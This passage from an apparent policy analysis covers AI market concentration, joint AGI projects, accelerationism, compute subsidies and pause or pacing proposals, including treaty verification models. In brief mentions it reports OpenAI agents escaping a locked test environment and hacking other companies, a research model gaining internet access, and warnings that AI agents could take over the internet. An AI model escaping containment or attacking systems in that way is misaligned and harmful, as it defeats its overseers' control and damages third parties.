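Supporters of a joint project have suggested ways to divide control over it, the most technical of which is to build a veto into the chips. Belfield describes hardware that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Engineers would first have to develop such chips without making them much slower or more expensive. The United States would also have to accept a foreign veto, although Belfield expects it to insist on the final decision in the partnership. Even then, a veto over training would not prevent misuse of a model that already exists.

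Allies could threaten to leave instead. This gives them influence while the project still needs their chips and money. Once the project has a large cluster and a very capable model, it may lose much less if they leave.

A second approach is to have several bodies oversee the project. Belfield wants strong supervision by Congress and the courts, along with protection for whistleblowers. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. But the secrecy that protects the weights from spies can also keep information from overseers. The government hid the Manhattan Project from Congress and even from the vice president.

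A third is to let many people use what the project makes. Forethought suggests that the project do only the first stage of training and safety tests, and that it be required to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would preserve competition in products, but the weights could be stolen from any company that received them. Hausenloy and colleagues face a similar trade-off when they consider replacing the single laboratory with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.

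All these safeguards are policies that the people in charge can reverse. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to rivals, whatever its managers intend, but a monopoly project has no rivals and would lose nothing if it stopped sharing, unless somebody could still force it to share. Forethought had seen no plan that convincingly explained what would make such a project respect its limits once it was very powerful.

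Forethought is far from certain, and stresses that a well-designed single project could be better than several badly regulated ones. Its guess depends partly on putting the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50%, and thinks a merger would cut it substantially, could agree about the dangers of concentrated power and still prefer one project. Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) on how governments might build AGI together, but released most of it as unfinished work it did not plan to continue.

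The paper also does not accept that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one, and governments can work closely with several companies, as they do in defence.

### What governments had done by December 2026

No government had merged its frontier developers by early December 2026. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", the nearest thing to an official American endorsement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this recommendation in arguing that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) objects that such nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

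American politicians have shown more interest in public stakes in AI companies than in merging them. In June 2026, President Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving the public a stake in them, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). No legal mechanism existed for either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then floated the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*). A government with 5% of each company would share in the profits, but the companies would still compete and make their own decisions about safety. Opponents of even this much government involvement include the R Street Institute (2026, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*).

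Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body would inspect developers without replacing them.

Europe has gone furthest towards a joint laboratory. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, as announced in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a non-profit laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

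EFAI resembles CERN much more than MAGIC. It has no exclusive rights, and its purpose is to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese developers, so if it succeeds there will be one more frontier developer. Success will be difficult on its present budget. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Spread evenly, that is €160 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

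## Proposals to keep many developers active while progress continues

Like EFAI's founders, several groups want to add developers, or at least avoid losing any, without halting progress. General accelerationists rely on free markets. Supporters of defensive acceleration want protective technology to advance first. Others would prepare society to absorb harm instead of restricting who can build AI, or would have governments fund open models and compute. These groups disagree about how dangerous AI is, so they respond differently to the worry that more developers would make the race faster and more dangerous.

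### General acceleration

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. One of its founders is Guillaume Verdon, who runs the chip company Extropic and posts as "Beff Jezos". An early statement of the philosophy, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, describes capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to whoever makes good use of them. It argues that competition finds uses for a new technology better than central control does, because regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system. It also argues that a hierarchy fails if the people at the top are corrupt.

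The *Notes* support this with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links how fast a population's average fitness rises to the variance in fitness. A similar calculation works for companies. If three equally large companies grow at 0%, 10% and 20% a year, their average growth rate is 10% and the variance is 0.0067, so the average rises at first by about 0.67 percentage points a year as the fastest company gains market share. With rates of −10%, 10% and 30%, it would rise four times as fast.

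Variety speeds up adaptation in this sense, but "fitness" here means only growth, and the fastest-growing company may not be the safest. Average fitness also rises because the fastest-growing company takes share from the others, so the process that e/acc celebrates can end in concentration.

The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023) and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (404 Media). 404 Media objects that he is attacking a straw man, since most of the people he criticises like technology too.

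In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from that June, Andreessen wrote that he wanted large companies to build AI as fast as they could, but without government protection from start-ups and open-source developers. This would remove legal barriers to entry but leave the cost of training unchanged. General acceleration also includes no way to rescue a developer that runs out of money.

American policy has moved some way in this direction. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Unlike Andreessen's essay, the one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards.

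### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to Andreessen a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that delaying technology by even a decade does great harm, and cited a century of rising life expectancy. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone would not lead to the right direction.

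Buterin had also polled people on three platforms about technology too dangerous for everyone to use. He asked whether they would prefer to give one organisation a monopoly on it or delay it by ten years. Large majorities chose the delay for each of the three monopolists he named. The voters were presumably mostly his own followers, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

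His alternative is d/acc, which he expands in *d/acc* (2025) as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up protective technology more than technology that can harm people. He covers large-scale physical protection, defence against disease, cybersecurity and defence against false information. Air filters and early detection of outbreaks, for example, help against any new virus, whoever made it. He prefers defences that don't require people to trust a central authority.

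Buterin fears concentration partly because of the mathematics of growth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he warned that a small lead would widen if AI improved faster than exponentially, as in the growth equation when φ is above 1. He thought a sudden leap would be worst, because whoever made it could use it to make all the other leaps first.

d/acc mostly creates developers of protective products. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First, for example, has run an incubator for defensive technology. A company that makes air filters or finds software bugs doesn't add to the number of frontier developers, but it may help keep that number up indirectly. If society can withstand more misuse, governments have less reason to restrict powerful models to a few trusted companies.

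### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies still have to turn these into useful products, and hospitals, banks and governments have to change how they work before they can rely on the products.

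Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful models in the hands of a few developers, which they call nonproliferation. They think nonproliferation would create single points of failure and be very hard to enforce as training gets cheaper.

They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm wherever it comes from. They would put the main defences against phishing in email filters and web browsers, because attackers can always find a model to help write the emails. This overlaps a lot with d/acc, but Buterin takes the possibility of a sudden jump to superintelligence much more seriously, so he also wants a way to stop.

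Their approach would help newcomers mainly by avoiding licences and other restrictions that only large companies could afford to comply with. It would not fund any new frontier developer.

### State support for open models and compute

Governments can also pay to keep developers active. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models but left developers to decide whether to release their weights. It noted that buyers of large amounts of compute often have to sign long contracts that start-ups and universities can't afford. It proposed financial markets for compute, like those for commodities, so that smaller buyers could buy compute for shorter periods. It also supported the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers access to compute, data and models.

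Nathan Lambert started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) the following month because Chinese open-weight models were overtaking American ones. He wanted American laboratories that would train open models with more than 10,000 leading chips. At about the same time, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the non-profit Allen Institute for AI $152 million over five years for open models and the infrastructure to build them.

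Prosus, a technology investor, reports that the European Commission is spending €20 billion on four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 next-generation chips. Private partners are expected to provide much of the money. Prosus puts Europe's current share of the world's AI compute below 5%.

### What subsidised compute would buy

In the Cournot model of entry, a subsidy that pays a share σ of every firm's fixed cost raises the number of firms the market supports to about

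n = √(S/((1 − σ)F)) − 1

With S = 100 and F = 25, the market supports one firm. It supports two if a subsidy covers 56% of F, and four if the subsidy covers 84%. Those are large shares of a cost that already runs to billions of dollars. If firms choose how much to spend, as in Sutton's theory, they may use the subsidy to train bigger models, and the number of firms may not rise.

The formula that predicts a developer's lag from its compute can also be applied to an ATOM laboratory with 10,000 new chips. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, the laboratory would have had about a seventieth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The formula predicts that it would be 21 months behind, even if it knew every algorithm OpenAI used.

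A developer with a European gigafactory to itself would have had a seventh of OpenAI's compute and been about ten months behind. But if the gigafactory opened at the end of 2027 and OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year until then, the developer would have less than a hundredth as much and be almost two years behind. Many companies and universities will probably share each site, so each of them would have much less compute.

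Public compute seems more likely to produce followers and users than frontier developers. It can still be worth the money, because universities need chips to study AI safety and small companies need them to adapt models. A government that wanted another frontier developer would have to give most of the chips to one organisation and keep buying more every year.

### Public laboratories and funded open models

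Switzerland has shown what a public laboratory can do with a modest amount of compute. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, along with its weights, training data and code. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

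GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained later, took about 150 times as much. Apertus gave Switzerland a team that can train a large model and gave everyone else a training recipe to study, but it did not bring a new developer to the frontier.

Publicly funded open-weight models help keep developers behind the frontier active by giving them something to build on. These models would matter more if Meta, Alibaba and other companies stopped publishing weights, because a public laboratory could promise to keep publishing its own. However, the best American open-weight model comes from Amazon, which can pay for its own training.

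### Rules for changing suppliers

Portability rules help a developer leave a cloud company that raises its prices or competes with it. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027.

Charges for moving data are probably a small part of the problem for frontier developers. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, moving 10 petabytes costs $500,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of a training run. Rewriting software for different chips may cost much more, and a developer that has committed to years of spending with one cloud company may have to pay for capacity it no longer uses. Portability also can't help if no other supplier has spare chips. Portability is more useful to small developers and to companies that build applications.

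### Combining specialised models

A different approach would make the best general model less important. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes "expert orchestration", which combines many models behind one interface. Programs called judges score the models on qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias. A router then uses those scores to send each request, or each part of it, to a suitable model. The developer of a very good legal model could find customers this way without building a good chatbot too.

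Suppose a general model answers 80% of questions correctly in every field, while specialised models answer 88% correctly in their own fields and 50% elsewhere. If the router chooses the right specialist with probability q, the combined system answers 88q + 50(1 − q) percent of questions correctly. It beats the general model only if q is above about 0.79.

Existing systems show that routing can work. Quirke and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, which tries one model at a time and stops when a judge accepts the answer. It cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality. On another set of tests, a similar system beat single models at several cost levels, but its success depended heavily on how good the judge was.

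Several members of the team work at Martian, which sells model routing, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. The team concedes that many specialised models are adaptations of general ones. In that case, orchestration would support more followers, but they would still depend on a few frontier developers for their base models. The team also acknowledges that one company might come to control the routing. That company would then determine which models got customers, much as a search engine determines which websites get visitors.

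### How the market could change the answer

The most helpful measure depends on which of Gahntz's four futures for the AI market comes about. The table describes each future, and its last column gives an inference about which measure would help new developers most.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who can compete | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many companies near the frontier | Access to rented chips and easy switching |
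| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very rich companies | Very large subsidies |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Different leaders in different fields | Access to data, and fair routing |
| Big AI | No | High | The largest technology companies | Very large subsidies |

In late 2026, the market looks most like Brent Crude AI, named after an oil that is much the same whoever sells it but expensive to extract, because the leading models have similar scores and are very expensive to train. But if customers with hard tasks will pay much more for the best model, Big AI may be a better description. Either way, the public programmes above are too small to bring a developer to the frontier. They would achieve more in the two low-cost scenarios, where private developers would also need less help.

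Gahntz therefore recommends measures that would be useful in most or all of these futures. Governments could require interoperability, make it easier to leave a cloud provider, use their own purchases to support alternatives, and attach structural conditions to public AI spending. Such a condition could require a subsidised data centre to reserve some of its chips for new developers.

### The danger of adding frontier developers

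Having more frontier developers may push each of them to move faster and may spread dangerous capabilities to more actors. In most race models, adding the second and third competitors does the most damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, raised the concern about dangerous capabilities in *AI #197* (2026), after a series of discoveries about cryptography. He warned that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody planned for, and that some could be terrifying, especially if American closed models did not have a large lead.

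General accelerationists mostly deny that the danger justifies slowing down. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* present the spread of more capable forms of intelligence as natural and desirable, and express no particular loyalty to biological life. Some e/acc supporters call themselves post-humanists. This comes close to conceding the objection of those who want people to remain in charge.

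Their argument from evolution also assumes that mistakes are survivable. Companies can learn from a competitor's bankruptcy, but no one would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone. The point about corrupt hierarchies is stronger, because it supports having several developers however fast AI progresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that competition has tempted companies in many industries to neglect safety, and that regulators have dealt with the problem in each one. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo has done better than less careful rivals. If organisations take years to adopt AI, regulators have time to notice problems and respond.

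This reply seems weakest where dangerous uses don't depend on slow institutions. A criminal can start using a new model the day its weights come out, while a hospital may take months to install the fixes. AI developers also use their own models for research as soon as they can, so slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection if the danger comes from that research.

Supporters of open models and public compute can argue that these programmes mostly fund developers behind the frontier, who do little to speed it up, and that safety researchers need models they can examine. But this defence weakens as the programmes succeed. The American plan is also meant to win a race with China, so speed is one of its purposes.

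In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz objects to exempting open models from safety law. He argues that a bill can't address catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides. This seems right for models capable of catastrophic harm. A law could still exempt weaker open models, and that exemption would cover most of what small developers release today.

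Orchestration, or combining models, may keep more developers active, and Quirke and colleagues suggest it could also produce AGI earlier than building ever larger models. They expect it to be safer because each model would do only part of a task and people could replace any model they didn't trust. These safeguards would be much less useful if the models shared the same flaws, as they likely would if they all came from the same base model.

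### Why d/acc has a different answer

Buterin accepts that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, and tries to reduce the harm that each developer or user can do. In the earlier example of a head start for defenders, deploying protection twice as fast helped more than doubling the head start. Better defences can therefore help more than keeping a model secret for longer, at least for threats that people know how to defend against.

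He would also slow AI down if necessary. His 2025 proposals, as described by Bitcoinist, start with liability rules and add a worldwide "soft pause" button if those are too weak. The most powerful AI computers would contain chips that need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. At the end of 2025, that would have left the world with between 160,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using.

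Buterin has since argued more openly for slowing down. Coinlive reports that in a 2026 debate with Verdon, he said reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarises Verdon's position as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports that in November of that year Buterin backed a slowdown in the race to build data centres. He still wants power over AI to be dispersed, so d/acc is compatible with having many developers that all go slowly.

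That November he also argued with the blogger Scott Alexander over what safety-minded developers should do if governments fail to stop the race. Alexander had defended a "Plan C", in which these developers get as far ahead of less careful rivals as they can. Just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause, and they use their lead to make one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up.

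Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that almost everyone in a race believes they are the good side. He argues that racing for a lead is what Alexander calls a symmetric weapon, one that works as well for bad people as for good ones. He has more sympathy for open-weight developers, including Chinese ones. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he would strengthen defences outside the leading developers, broaden access to open-weight models and split up model weights, presumably so that no organisation could run a model alone. He also wants international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

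In a response quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one. The two men therefore agree more about pausing than about what to do without a pause.

Plan C also needs a longer lead than anyone seems to have. Closed models have a public lead of about three months, and unreleased models may add to it, but three months is not long to solve a problem researchers have worked on for years. Timing is also a problem for d/acc, because its defences have to be ready before the attacks they are meant to stop. If automated research suddenly accelerates, defences built with last year's AI may not be good enough.

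### Sharing gains and access

Trailing developers would have less reason to race if they could count on a share of what the winner gets. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 and five developers agree to divide 60% of that equally. The winner then gets 40 + 12 = 52 and each of the others gets 12, so the gap between winning and losing falls from 100 to 40. A windfall clause would work like this, but the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming much more powerful than everyone it had promised to pay.

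OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that came close to building AGI first, if that project shared its values and cared about safety. This would reduce the number of competitors just when racing was most dangerous. However, OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival qualified, and would have strong commercial reasons to say no.

Countries could bargain for access to frontier models instead of building their own. Kaltheuner discusses a proposal called "Europe 2031", under which Europe would host data centres for American cloud companies in return for guaranteed access. These data centres would run models, not train them. Europe would aim to host 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, and eventually closer to 25%, its share of the world economy. The Netherlands, Germany and France would also form a coalition with countries such as the UK,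 Canada, Japan and South Korea to bargain together.

Kaltheuner warns that the build-out would have drawbacks and depends on uncertain assumptions. The order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut off two of its models, also shows how fragile access could be. A guarantee from an American company offers little protection if the US government can override it, so Europe would need a commitment from Washington too. Hosting the data centres would give Europe some leverage, since it could threaten to stop running American models if it lost access to the best ones.

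## How a pause or a slower pace would work, and who would gain

Buterin and Alexander disagree about racing, but both would rather slow down. How a slowdown affects the number of developers depends on whom it covers. The developers behind the leader catch up if only the leader stops, but if everyone stops, the leader keeps its lead without having to outdo anyone.

### Pause proposals since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI in the same month. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports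 it. Unlike the letter, the statement set no date for resuming.

A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty for such a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes the treaty as combining controls on chips with restrictions on research. Under the treaty, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but not do research to make frontier models more capable.

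Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A (July 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

That month, employees of the leading developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A day later it had more than 1,200 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they do not ask anybody to slow down yet.

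Two events may help explain the support. In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

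### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

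His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this might need an antitrust waiver.
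- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, without waiting for its rivals.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

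*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model, during which nobody could use it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could block releases, and even training runs, that posed an unacceptable risk.

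He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safely. But he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

### The reply from people who want a pause

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

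The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he concludes that he had overestimated how much Amodei wanted to slow down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

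The main question is how long the safety work will take. If Amodei's year or two is enough, slowing down in democratic countries might nearly suffice. If the work takes a decade, no American lead could be long enough. A weakness of Lifland's plan is that the United States would use up its lead while negotiating. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is a short time to negotiate an arms-control treaty.

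### How much the milder measures would slow progress

The growth equation can show what a waiting period does. Suppose that φ = 1 and that researchers must use the model from w years ago, so that dA/dt = k·A(t − w). Capability still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate g that satisfies

g = k·e^(−gw)

A 60-day wait (w = 0.164) slows a developer that would have grown at a rate of 1 per year to 0.87, a 13% reduction. It slows one that would have grown at a rate of 4 to 2.6, a 35% reduction. The wait therefore slows progress only a little at ordinary speeds and more as AI research speeds up, which is presumably why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor.

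More detailed models also show modest effects. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's simulation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that the delay is small because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The table combines their estimates with Lifland's and with one for a cap on research compute.

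| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

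These figures all come from one research group or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the figures are roughly right, the waiting period would provide much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each developer would log what its chips do, classify each job as capability research or something else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Classifying jobs is the hard part. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety, and they admit that many cases are borderline.

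OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which is calculated from pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other measures. They point out that a model could be very capable without using the letter Z, in which case its perplexity on ordinary text would presumably understate its abilities.

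### What a pause would have to limit

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to restrict because they need huge data centres full of chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors could count the chips, and chipmakers could report who buys them. But better algorithms would erode a limit on compute alone, as they would MAGIC's cap, so the MIRI draft also restricts research.

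Research is much harder to police. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 equivalents, which is less than one ordinary AI server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so anyone trying to push the frontier would eventually need more chips and be easier to find.

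Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, some of which are not yet ready for use. AI systems could screen known developers' code for forbidden research, and inspectors could work at their sites, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Governments could use intelligence agencies, short-notice searches, and rewards and asylum for whistleblowers to detect secret projects. A US programme for reporting financial crimes gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

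Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to monitor for now. Automation would change that because AI systems that do research are easy to copy and hard to detect, although monitoring them raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Even at 10%, if progress fell in proportion to effort, halving the compute needed for training through better algorithms would take almost seven years instead of eight months. A cap on training runs would then have to fall only 1.7-fold over five years to keep the same capability out of reach, compared with 180-fold under MAGIC. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the researchers who broke the law might well be unusually able and determined.

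### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A pause becomes less stable as the number of chips grows, even if inspectors count every chip. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one six months behind the other, that stop capability research but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, the leader must detect this and respond before the follower catches up.

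At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. The gap in capability would be the same, but the follower would have more chips to close it with. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is close to the fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending.

The leader's response time, w, determines how much monitoring the agreement needs. If inspectors find a violation at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Let C be a country's payoff from keeping the agreement, R its payoff from an open race and T its payoff from cheating successfully. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

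m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w

But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, so if a unit of m costs η,

m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan uses C = 2.5, R = 1, T = 3.2 and η = 27. With these values, the first condition requires m to be at least 0.383/w and the second requires m to be below 0.056, so the response time w must be at least 6.9 months. At the start, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough. The response time falls below 6.9 months shortly before month 19, after which the countries would no longer be willing to pay for enough monitoring.

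| Change to the example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

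None of these comes close to the five-year pause in Plan A. A treaty that also stopped the growth in compute would keep the time from running out, which is a strong argument for including chip controls.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up for illustration. When Gan substitutes the 75% risk of catastrophe assumed elsewhere in the model, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the main example the leader restarts and still finishes first. The dates seem less reliable than the general point that the longer a pause lasts while chips accumulate, the less time either side has to react.

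### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice. In August, Axios reported that the company had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

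Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

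*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the training run starts late but with better methods.

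Both could be right, since Anthropic may lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without something like the audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose.

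### If only the leader stops

Some critics say that a slowdown among the largest companies could strengthen them just as others are trying to catch up, as NPR's Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. When only the leader stops, the opposite happens. A follower that is three months behind and does all its own research catches up in about three months. If it has been copying the leader, it takes longer, because there is less left to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version of Gan's model, if copying supplies a share q of the follower's progress when the leader stops,

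catch-up time = lag × (−ln(1 − q)/q)

| Share of progress from copying | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 4.2 months | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 12 months |

These catch-up times shorten as compute grows. In Gan's full model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without any copying. The best closed models were about six weeks apart in October, so a developer that paused alone could lose first place within three months.

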